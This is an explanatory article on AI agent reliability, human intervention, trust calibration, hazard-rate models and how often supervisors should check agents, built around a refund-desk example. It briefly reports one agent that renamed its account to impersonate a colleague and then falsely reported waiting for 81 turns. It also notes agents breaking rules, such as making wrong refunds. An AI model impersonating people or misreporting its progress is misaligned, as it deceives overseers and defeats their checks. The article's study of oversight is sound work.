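# Reliability, human intervention and trust in the deployment of AI agents

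## What reliability, human intervention and trust mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its models, uses this definition, which excludes chatbots that only answer. An agent's language model chooses a step, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses the next step. Each action taken with a tool is called a tool call. The cycle repeats until the task ends, something breaks or the agent reaches a preset limit.

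Agents now take on work that would take a skilled person hours, and people still stop, correct or approve them along the way. OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its two- to four-hour research assignments without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The other 54% needed a person or were not completed, and some of the work that looked finished needed substantial correction.

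A refund desk is a simpler example. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the request, looks up the order, decides whether the shop's policy allows a refund, pays, and writes to the customer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent, because it involves exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly. The five steps carry very different risks. If the agent looks up the wrong order, it can look again, and the mistake costs money only if the agent goes on to pay a refund based on it. A payment is harder to get back, and nobody can unsend the email.

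### Five ways a person steps in

Human intervention is when a person approves an agent's action, answers its question, corrects it, stops it or takes over from it. There are five kinds of intervention at the refund desk.

Approval comes before an action. The shop might require a supervisor to approve any refund above $500, so the agent prepares the payment, sends the supervisor a request called an approval prompt, and waits. (A company can also have a second model allow or block actions in the supervisor's place, which is an automatic permission check.) The agent asks a question when it needs information, such as which of a customer's two kettles a complaint is about, and an employee answers. In an interruption, a person stops the agent, for example after seeing that it is about to pay the same customer twice. In an escalation, the agent hands the whole case to an employee to finish, perhaps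 because it has failed three times to work out what the customer wants. Review happens afterwards, when somebody reads a sample of last week's closed cases. It can't prevent a bad payment, but it can lead the shop to recover the money or change the agent's instructions.

These kinds of intervention depend on different people or systems noticing the problem. An approval prompt appears because somebody wrote a rule in advance. Questions and escalations mostly depend on the agent recognizing that it is in difficulty, although a fixed limit on retries can also force a handover. Suppose the agent misreads a 30-day return window as 90 days and issues a $60 refund that the customer isn't owed. It detects no difficulty, so it neither asks nor escalates, and the refund is far below the supervisor's threshold. The customer is unlikely to complain, so the error will probably go unnoticed until a review,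 unless somebody happens to be watching.

People who build agents often sort these arrangements into two types. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot proceed past certain points without a person. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the refund waits under the first arrangement and goes out under the second.

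Being on the loop helps only if there is time to act. Someone watching refunds can't stop a payment that clears in a second unless the shop adds a delay, such as an hour's hold on every refund. Without a delay, they can only review that refund afterwards, though they can still prevent the next one. Being in the loop can lead to approval fatigue, where people who must review every action end up approving without looking. For this reason, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends pausing only for high-risk operations. Anthropic found that as users of its coding agent, Claude Code, gain experience, they tend to move from being in the loop to being on it, approving fewer actions one by one and interrupting more.

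### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time. Its reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws these four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It illustrates the difference between capability and reliability with an airline's refund agent that receives the same request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. The agent is capable of giving the correct answer, whichever that is, but an airline that used it would treat identical customers differently.

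An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each get 60% of refund requests right. One always succeeds on the same 60%, the ordinary requests about broken kettles, and always fails on the rest. The shop can find out which requests it fails on and send those to staff. The other has a 60% chance of getting each request right, so the shop can't predict which ones it will get wrong, and an employee has to check them all.

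Researchers often express an agent's capability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take, and the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone.

Real agents seem to fall somewhere between the two agents at the refund desk. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the agent always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

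Rabanser and colleagues argue that a capable agent is sure to be reliable only in the limit of perfect accuracy, which agents have not reached. The case for treating these concerns as temporary does get stronger as accuracy rises, I think fairly clearly, because an agent that gets 99 refunds in 100 right has little room left to be inconsistent. But its accuracy doesn't show how serious the error in the remaining refund is.

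A misspelt name in the email and a payment of $6,000 instead of $60 each count as one failure, though only the payment error is a serious loss.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person filters its output, but still be unacceptable as an unattended system.

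Engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This is hard to apply to AI agents because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or on the range of requests an agent will meet. Any figure for an agent's reliability therefore depends on a choice about what to count. For example, if an agent skips an identity check but still pays the right person, the payment is a success when judged only by its outcome and a violation when judged by compliance with the rules.

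### Five levels of autonomy

The shop still has to decide how much the agent does alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they set out five levels according to the user's role. Their own worked example is a research report on the economic impact of generative AI. The same levels carry over to the kettle:

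| Level | User's role | How the refund goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The employee runs the case. The agent finds the order or drafts a reply on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work. The employee can edit what the agent produces or take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks for advice. The employee can pause and redirect it, but may have no way to take over directly. |
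| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the employee only when it gets stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The employee can read the activity log and has an emergency off-switch. |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. A level 3 agent asks the employee how generous the shop wants to be with a loyal customer, while a level 4 agent chooses $60 itself and asks the employee to approve it.

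Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which at a refund desk would be the customer. Because the customer has no approve button, "user" here means the employee who works with the agent. The levels have no obvious place for an employee who approves nothing in advance but watches closely and corrects individual cases. That employee has more control than an observer and gets fewer prompts than an approver.

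Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow, simple task. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act that an agent's tools give it. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it can be highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision.

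This seems right as a point about design, and it means that the level at which an agent operates is poor evidence of what it could do. But level and capability are harder to separate when the aim is to choose a level well. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first with no help, then with approvals, then with consultation and so on, until it reaches a set success rate. The help it needed determines its level, so a more capable agent will tend to get a higher one. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead scores the code that runs an agent for its impact and oversight, without giving the agent any task, which comes closer to measuring the design decision itself.

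### Trust, and whose trust it is

A shop that moves its agent from level 1 to level 4 is relying on it more, partly because it trusts the agent. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, so the question of trust arises only when something can go wrong. They add that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, as it roughly is for a supervisor with a thousand refunds a day to check.

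Trust in this sense is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. A person can have one without the other. An employee with forty cases waiting may approve a refund without trusting the agent, and another may trust it but still find it quicker to do the job by hand. Approval records therefore show reliance but are not enough to establish trust. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares definitions of trust, describes a person weighing trust against the risk they perceive and forming an intention to rely or not as a result.

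Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. For an AI agent, this means relying on it as far as its reliability at the task in hand warrants. An agent may be excellent at finding orders but poor at working out partial refunds, and an employee who trusts it equally at both will check the lookups too much and the refund calculations too little. The agent's own confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the agent is right, so that, for example, about 90% of the refunds it marks as 90% certain are correct. Employees can use that confidence to decide what to check.

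Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named three ways that the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, where people depend on automation more than they should and stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is under-reliance, which is often caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each that predates AI agents. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of automation. Parasuraman and Riley's third category is abuse, in which designers and managers automate without regard for the effect on human performance, and people get whatever work is left over. An example would be a shop that cuts its refund team to one person who clicks "approve" all day.

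Like the employee, the organisation that deploys the agent has to trust it, but on different evidence. The employee sees individual cases, while a manager may see only a monthly error rate and the cost of complaints. The public the agent affects, here the customers, usually see a single case and have no log or off-switch. Lee and See distinguish trust in an institution from trust in a particular agent, and a customer may accept an answer because it appears under the company's name.

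Rabanser and colleagues recount a dispute that shows how these positions differ, in which a customer relied on Air Canada's chatbot and the airline was held liable for the chatbot's error. The chatbot told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, so he bought a full-fare ticket. The airline then refused the refund because its actual policy ruled it out. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot only gave information, so it was not an agent in the sense used here.

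### Why people withhold independence

Anthropic argues that there is a deployment overhang, meaning that agents could handle more independence than people give them. Suppose the shop's $500 refund limit looks like an example. The agent may be worse at large refunds, in which case the limit is sensible and the overhang is smaller than it appears. Or the agent may be as accurate as the staff, but the manager doesn't know or believe it.

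The limit may also be correct even if the agent is good and the manager knows exactly how good. Say the agent gets one refund in a hundred wrong, each error loses the full amount, and a supervisor's check costs $5 and always catches the error. Checking a $60 refund then saves 60 cents on average, less than the check costs, while checking a $900 refund saves $9. The break-even point is $500, which is where the shop set its limit.

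OpenAI advises companies to keep human oversight of high-risk actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. This advice combines three possible reasons for withholding independence from an agent, which are that the agent fails, that people misjudge it, and that its failures have serious consequences. The first calls for a better agent, the second for better information about the agent, and the third for payments that are easier to reverse.

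## Theory: how errors build up and how often to check

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To complete 90% of such tasks, it could average no more than about one error every 950 steps. This compounding is the simplest explanation of why agents that do well on short tasks still need people on long ones.

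The calculation is too pessimistic if an agent notices and repairs its own mistakes. An agent at the refund desk that opens the wrong order may see that the customer's name doesn't match and look again. If it repairs 80% of its errors before they do any damage, the damaging error rate falls to 0.2% per step, the same rate as if it made 80% fewer errors. It then completes about 82% of 100-step tasks.

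It is less clear how often agents repair their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Looking only at failed runs probably makes agents seem worse at repair than they are, since runs in which an agent fixed its mistake would often have succeeded and been left out. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) found that each standard deviation of extra checking by agents of their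 work on earlier tasks went with 18% lower odds of a wrong or missing answer on the next, though this is only a correlation.

Dependence between steps can also lower reliability, because one misstep makes another more likely. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that after one step off the usual solution path, the next step is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured ten models over 23,392 runs and found that average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was steeper than it would be if steps were independent. The paper attributes the drop to agents persisting in their errors.

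Bunching alone raises success on long tasks, because if the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, more runs finish with none. Success can fall faster than it would if steps were independent only if errors also become more frequent or harder to repair as tasks get longer, or if the longer tasks are harder at each step. The average barely moved between the long tasks (51%) and the very long ones (52%), which doesn't look like steadily worsening decay.

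### The constant hazard model

Steps are an awkward unit, because one agent's single step may be another's five. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead, measured as the time a skilled human would need for the task. Ord's model has one assumption, which is that the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given that the agent hasn't failed so far) stays constant. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

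S(t) = exp(−ht)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also determines how quickly the time horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord compared the model with METR's data, the best agent at the time, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which is close to the predicted 0.32 given how noisy the data were.

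Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks, compared with the roughly 6% that a constant hazard would have given.

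### The Weibull curve, and Ord's retraction

The next simplest model in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, is the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and k sets its shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises.

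Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and got a k below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. k hardly changed as models improved, and nearly all the progress came from s. The value of 0.6 is rough, since *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9.

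Changing k has little effect near the 50% horizon but a very large effect far from it. The table shows what each value implies for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Shape | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 64-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 14 minutes | 5.2 hours | 96% | 6% |
| k = 0.6 (agents) | 50 seconds | 2.4 hours | 88% | 20% |
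| k = 0.37 (humans) | 0.6 seconds | 45 minutes | 78% | 31% |

A lower k therefore means a higher success rate on very long tasks, but it makes high reliability harder to achieve on short ones. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two days might be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

The bottom row gives reason to doubt the Weibull curve for short tasks. The curve predicts that people who succeed at half of all 16-hour tasks reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 0.6 seconds, but they can presumably do many longer tasks that reliably. If the curve is that inaccurate for people, it could be badly wrong for agents too.

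### The uncertainty about 99% horizons

METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which Ord reports fits the data about as well as the Weibull, or slightly better. It gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull does. If that ratio held for the 16-hour agent, its 99% horizon would be about 17 minutes instead of 50 seconds. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

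More analysis of the same data seems unlikely to settle this. In a March 2026 research note, METR fitted about a dozen alternative curves, then tested them by holding out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, followed by the Weibull and the ordinary log-logistic, which were close to each other. Each model typically attempts each of the suite's approximately 230 tasks eight times, which gives roughly 1,800 runs per model, spread over tasks from one second to more than 20 hours long. Estimating a success rate near 99% to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 independent runs at a single task length.

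METR also found that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, so one of its alternative models caps the success rate at 99.5%, however short the task. Under that cap, an agent has no 99.9% horizon, and if the true cap were below 99%, it would have no 99% horizon either. A shop that wants fewer than one bad refund in a hundred cannot get its failure rate from any of these curves, so the practical option is to run the agent on a few thousand of its own refunds and count the bad ones.

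### Whether the hazard really falls during a task

Ord says in his retraction that hazard rates fall as the task goes on. Zhao shows that the curve can't establish that they fall within a single run, so it doesn't justify a supervisor relaxing once an agent has worked for an hour without trouble.

The curve can mislead because it compares different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, which has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of them, and half are easy, with a 90% chance per hour. Average success is then 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks, 43% on three-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. Anyone who saw only these averages would conclude that the chance of failing in the next hour falls from 30% to 24%, then 19%, then 16%. This hazard is actually constant within every task, but it appears to fall because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes.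 Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Running the same task twice helps to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, two one-hour runs of the same task should both succeed as often as one two-hour run does, which is 53% of the time in the example. If the two short runs both succeed more often than that, the hazard rises as a task goes on.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. The results did not point clearly to a falling hazard for any model. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older of two data releases, and for three of the five that allowed the comparison in the newer one. But this evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer release that people had actually been timed on. The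 test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that carries on. If tasks that take people longer are disproportionately harder for agents, the data would look the same as if the hazard were rising.

A few experiments measure the hazard within a run directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a simulated waiting test, in which a model fails if it eats before the time is up. GPT-4o-mini had a low, nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three minutes, and Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked at the start and again near the end. The models are small or old and the task is artificial, but the differences suggest that the hazard may have no single shape.

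A k of 0.6 is still a fair summary of how success varies across a mixed set of tasks, so the accuracy of the table above depends on how well the curve fits. But that value of k does not justify a supervisor's decision to stop watching a run because the first hour went well.

### How often to check

Engineers faced a version of the supervisor's problem long before AI agents existed. A computer job that crashes has to restart from its last saved state, called a checkpoint. Each save takes time, but longer gaps between saves mean more work to redo after a crash. In 1974, Young derived an approximate formula for the best interval between saves in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*.

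The same reasoning works, as an illustration, for a person who checks an agent. Suppose the person checks every T hours, each check costs c, the agent makes h errors per hour that it doesn't repair by itself, and an hour of lost work is worth w. The cost per hour is then roughly

c/T + hwT/2

The first term is the cost of checking. The second is the cost of errors. An error can occur at any point between two checks, so on average it spoils half an interval of work before anybody finds it. Longer intervals reduce the first cost and raise the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + hw/2, is zero, which gives

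T = √(2c/(hw))

At this interval, the time spent saving checkpoints equals the expected time spent redoing work lost to failures. Young's example was an IBM computer installation that averaged 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save its state. For this system, the formula gives a checkpoint every 21 minutes.

Suppose that each check of an agent's work is equivalent to losing five minutes of work. If the agent's half-life is two hours, h is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 errors per hour, and the best interval between checks is about 42 minutes. If its half-life is 20 hours, the best interval is about 2.2 hours. An agent that is ten times as reliable can therefore work only about three times as long between checks, because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate. The combined loss from checks and errors falls by the same factor, from about 14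 minutes in every hour to less than five. This is one reason to expect human intervention to decline more slowly than agents improve.

If the half-life comes from a time horizon, these minutes measure how long a skilled human would take to do the work. An agent may do 42 minutes of human work in five minutes, in which case the checks would come every five minutes of actual running time.

Checking twice or half as often as the optimum raises the total overhead by only 25%. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the error rate, misjudging that rate by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two and so adds the same 25%. Uncertainty about hazard rates therefore matters much less for choosing an interval than for estimating a 99% horizon.

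The analogy with computer checkpoints is imperfect because Young assumed that a failure is noticed at once, as a crash is, while an agent's error can go unnoticed. The work at risk is then whatever the agent builds on top of the error. This still averages half an interval, as long as the reviewer can find where the error entered and keep everything before it. If the reviewer has to discard all the work since the last check, the second cost doubles and the best interval drops from 42 minutes to 29.

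Computers have silent errors too, when faulty hardware corrupts data without stopping the job. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, point out that the last saved state may already contain the error. They propose verifying the data immediately before saving it, so that there is always a good copy to return to. The equivalent for an agent is to keep the last version of its work that a person has reviewed, as well as the latest version.

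*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model designed specifically for agents. The model works step by step and counts the time a person needs to confirm the work, find an error and correct it, plus the time the agent needs to redo the steps. To test it, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average when participants checked at the points calculated with the model, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a planted error, so the saving would probably be smaller with an agent that usually gets things right.

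### Reviewers who miss errors

So far every check has caught every error. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches an error with probability d, and that each check is a fresh chance to catch it. The error still does damage for half an interval on average before the first check. After that it survives for another 1/d − 1 full intervals on average, so the second cost changes from hwT/2 to

hwT(1/d − 1/2)

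If the reviewer catches half of all errors, this loss triples for any given interval. For the agent with the two-hour half-life, the best interval falls from 42 minutes to 24, and the total time lost rises from about 14 minutes per hour to 25. Measuring d in practice requires experiments on reviewers.

The formula optimistically assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching an error. A supervisor who has misunderstood the returns policy will miss the same error at every check. Checking more often can also lower d. If approval fatigue sets in, a reviewer who checks every 24 minutes may catch a smaller share of errors than one who checks every 42, which would cancel some of the benefit of the extra checks. The formula also assumes there is always another check, but an error missed at the last one reaches the customer.

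### Hazard rates that change during a task

Evenly spaced checks are best only if the hazard is constant. If it changes slowly, using the same formula with the current hazard is a reasonable approximation. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* solves the problem properly by letting the frequency of checks vary continuously over time.

If the hazard for the agent with the two-hour half-life falls within a task, with a k of 0.6, the best interval is about 33 minutes when the agent is ten minutes in and about 54 minutes when it is two hours in. If k is above 1, the checks should get closer together instead. The evidence doesn't settle which is right, and the difference is small enough that even spacing looks like a sensible default.

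There is a separate argument for one early check. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. If the hazard were constant, the median would be about 42% for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Harder tasks would lower that figure, as would their rule of recording the earliest fault that led to the failure, so the gap may overstate how much goes wrong at the start. Early errors also waste the most time if they aren't caught. When Zhou and colleagues planted an error early in the task, intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29%. The checks cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

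When the risk of each step is known, checks can be spaced according to that risk. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which an agent's success rates on five steps are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the first step is confirmed, their model places checks after steps two, three and five, but not four.

### Checking before irreversible actions

This analysis assumes that a person who finds an error can go back to the last good state. The formula measures the harm from an error in hours of wasted work, so finding the error sooner reduces the harm. But if an agent sends a payment to a stranger's account, the money is lost at the moment of payment. The loss is the same whether a supervisor notices after half a minute or half a day, so shortening T doesn't reduce it.

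The only check that helps comes before the action. It is worth making when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and d and c are the reviewer's detection rate and the cost of the check, as before. The shop's $500 refund limit follows from this rule if the supervisor catches every error. If the supervisor catches only half of them, the break-even point rises to $1,000.

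Poor reviewers (a lower d) are therefore a reason to check more often when the agent can redo the work. For irreversible actions, a lower d makes each check less valuable, and the shop may do better to limit how much the agent can pay. When the possible loss is large enough, though, even an unreliable check on an unlikely error is worth its cost. A one in 10,000 chance of deleting records worth $1 million is an expected loss of $100, so a $5 check that works half the time saves $50 on average. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks on high-stakes actions, however accurate the system estimates itself to be.

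Restoring an agent to an earlier state often does not fix a failure. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring can also add to the damage, because an agent restored to a point before a payment may pay again. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching an identifier to each request and ignoring duplicates, but a restored agent writes its request again, and the new version may not match the first.

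An organisation can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible for a while. The shop, for example, could hold every refund for an hour. The formula then applies again, but someone has to check at least once an hour. At the 2.2-hour interval that suits the more reliable agent, more than half of the refunds would clear before anyone looked at them.

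## Benchmark tests of how reliably agents work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most report the share of tasks an agent completes, often from a single attempt at each. This share reflects the agent's capability more than its reliability. To measure reliability, researchers have to give the agent the same task several times.

### Succeeding on every attempt

The simplest measure of reliability over repeated attempts is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures capability instead. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are random, its pass^8 is only 43% (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). If it always fails on the same tasks and succeeds on the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. A shop could then leave the tasks it fails to staff.

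Researchers estimate pass^k for a task as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, both runs succeeded in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

The GPT-5 agent that METR tested lies between the two extremes. It always passed a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed a third and varied on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks that vary, its overall success rate is 50% and its pass^8 is about 33%, nearly all of it from the tasks it always passes. If its failures were purely random, its pass^8 would be 0.4%.

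METR typically gives an agent only six to eight runs at each task, so "always" means that the agent succeeded in every one of those runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success at a task will often pass eight times in a row, so it would probably fail some of the "always" tasks occasionally. A company would need to see 59 straight successes at the same task to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1% or more.

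Failures cluster on particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's runs at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the odds of success depended only on the model and the task's length, and each run were independent.

Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that expresses the same pattern as a time horizon. Averaged over models, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If failures always fell on the same tasks, the two lengths would be equal. If failures were purely random, the four-run horizon would be the length at which a single run succeeds 84% of the time (0.84^4 ≈ 0.5). For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its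 50% horizon, the four-run horizon would then be more than four times shorter than the 50% horizon. So a partial division of work looks possible, but the shop would have to test the agent repeatedly to learn which tasks it does reliably.

### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent can succeed every time on the same request and still be unreliable in other ways, such as failing when a customer words the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues therefore split their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics. Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, and the final version, for the machine learning conference ICML, covers 15, from GPT-4 Turbo to mid-2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

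Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. tau-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent talks to customers and can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so they kept only the other 26.

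Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed data formats and tool names. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model searched the record of the run for broken rules.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, which run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The last column below gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents.

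| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are | 0.68–0.81 |
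| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same when formats and tool names change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same when the instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The chance that a success has higher stated confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
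| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. It uses only the Brier score for predictability, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. The overall score excludes safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a high average.

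Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The difference in order matters to an auditor who has to reconstruct why an agent issued a refund. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

Most agents coped well with broken tools. Rewording the instructions lowered their performance more, even when the meaning stayed the same, as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.84 on the rewording metric, so it lost about a sixth of its successes when the wording changed.

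The newest models broke fewer rules. On tau-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but in the tracker the average violation is medium or worse for ten of the 15 agents. Even the most compliant agent broke a rule in about one task in a hundred. At that rate, an agent handling a thousand refunds a day would break a rule in about ten of them.

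### The outcome-consistency formula

The preprint contained a mistake that changes how to read its consistency scores. Princeton University's *Methodology*, the page that documented the metrics, gave outcome consistency for one task as

C = 1 − s²/(p(1 − p) + ε)

where p is the share of runs that succeeded, s² is the sample variance of the results and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The page said to set any negative result to zero.

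The trouble is in s². The usual formula for a sample variance divides by K − 1 instead of K, where K is the number of runs, and for results that are either 0 or 1 this gives

s² = p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1)

With five runs, s² is 1.25 times p(1 − p) whenever the runs disagree, so the score is about 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which is set to zero. When all five runs agree, s² is zero and the score is 1. Each task could therefore score only 0 or 1, and the average score was the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed.

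Four outside readers spotted the mistake. The corrected formula divides the variance actually observed, p(1 − p), by the largest variance possible, which is 0.25:

C = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Preprint | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The airline agent that approved a refund three times and denied it twice scores 0.04 under the new formula. An agent whose five runs agreed on 80% of tasks and split four to one on the rest scores 0.87, up from 0.80 under the old formula.

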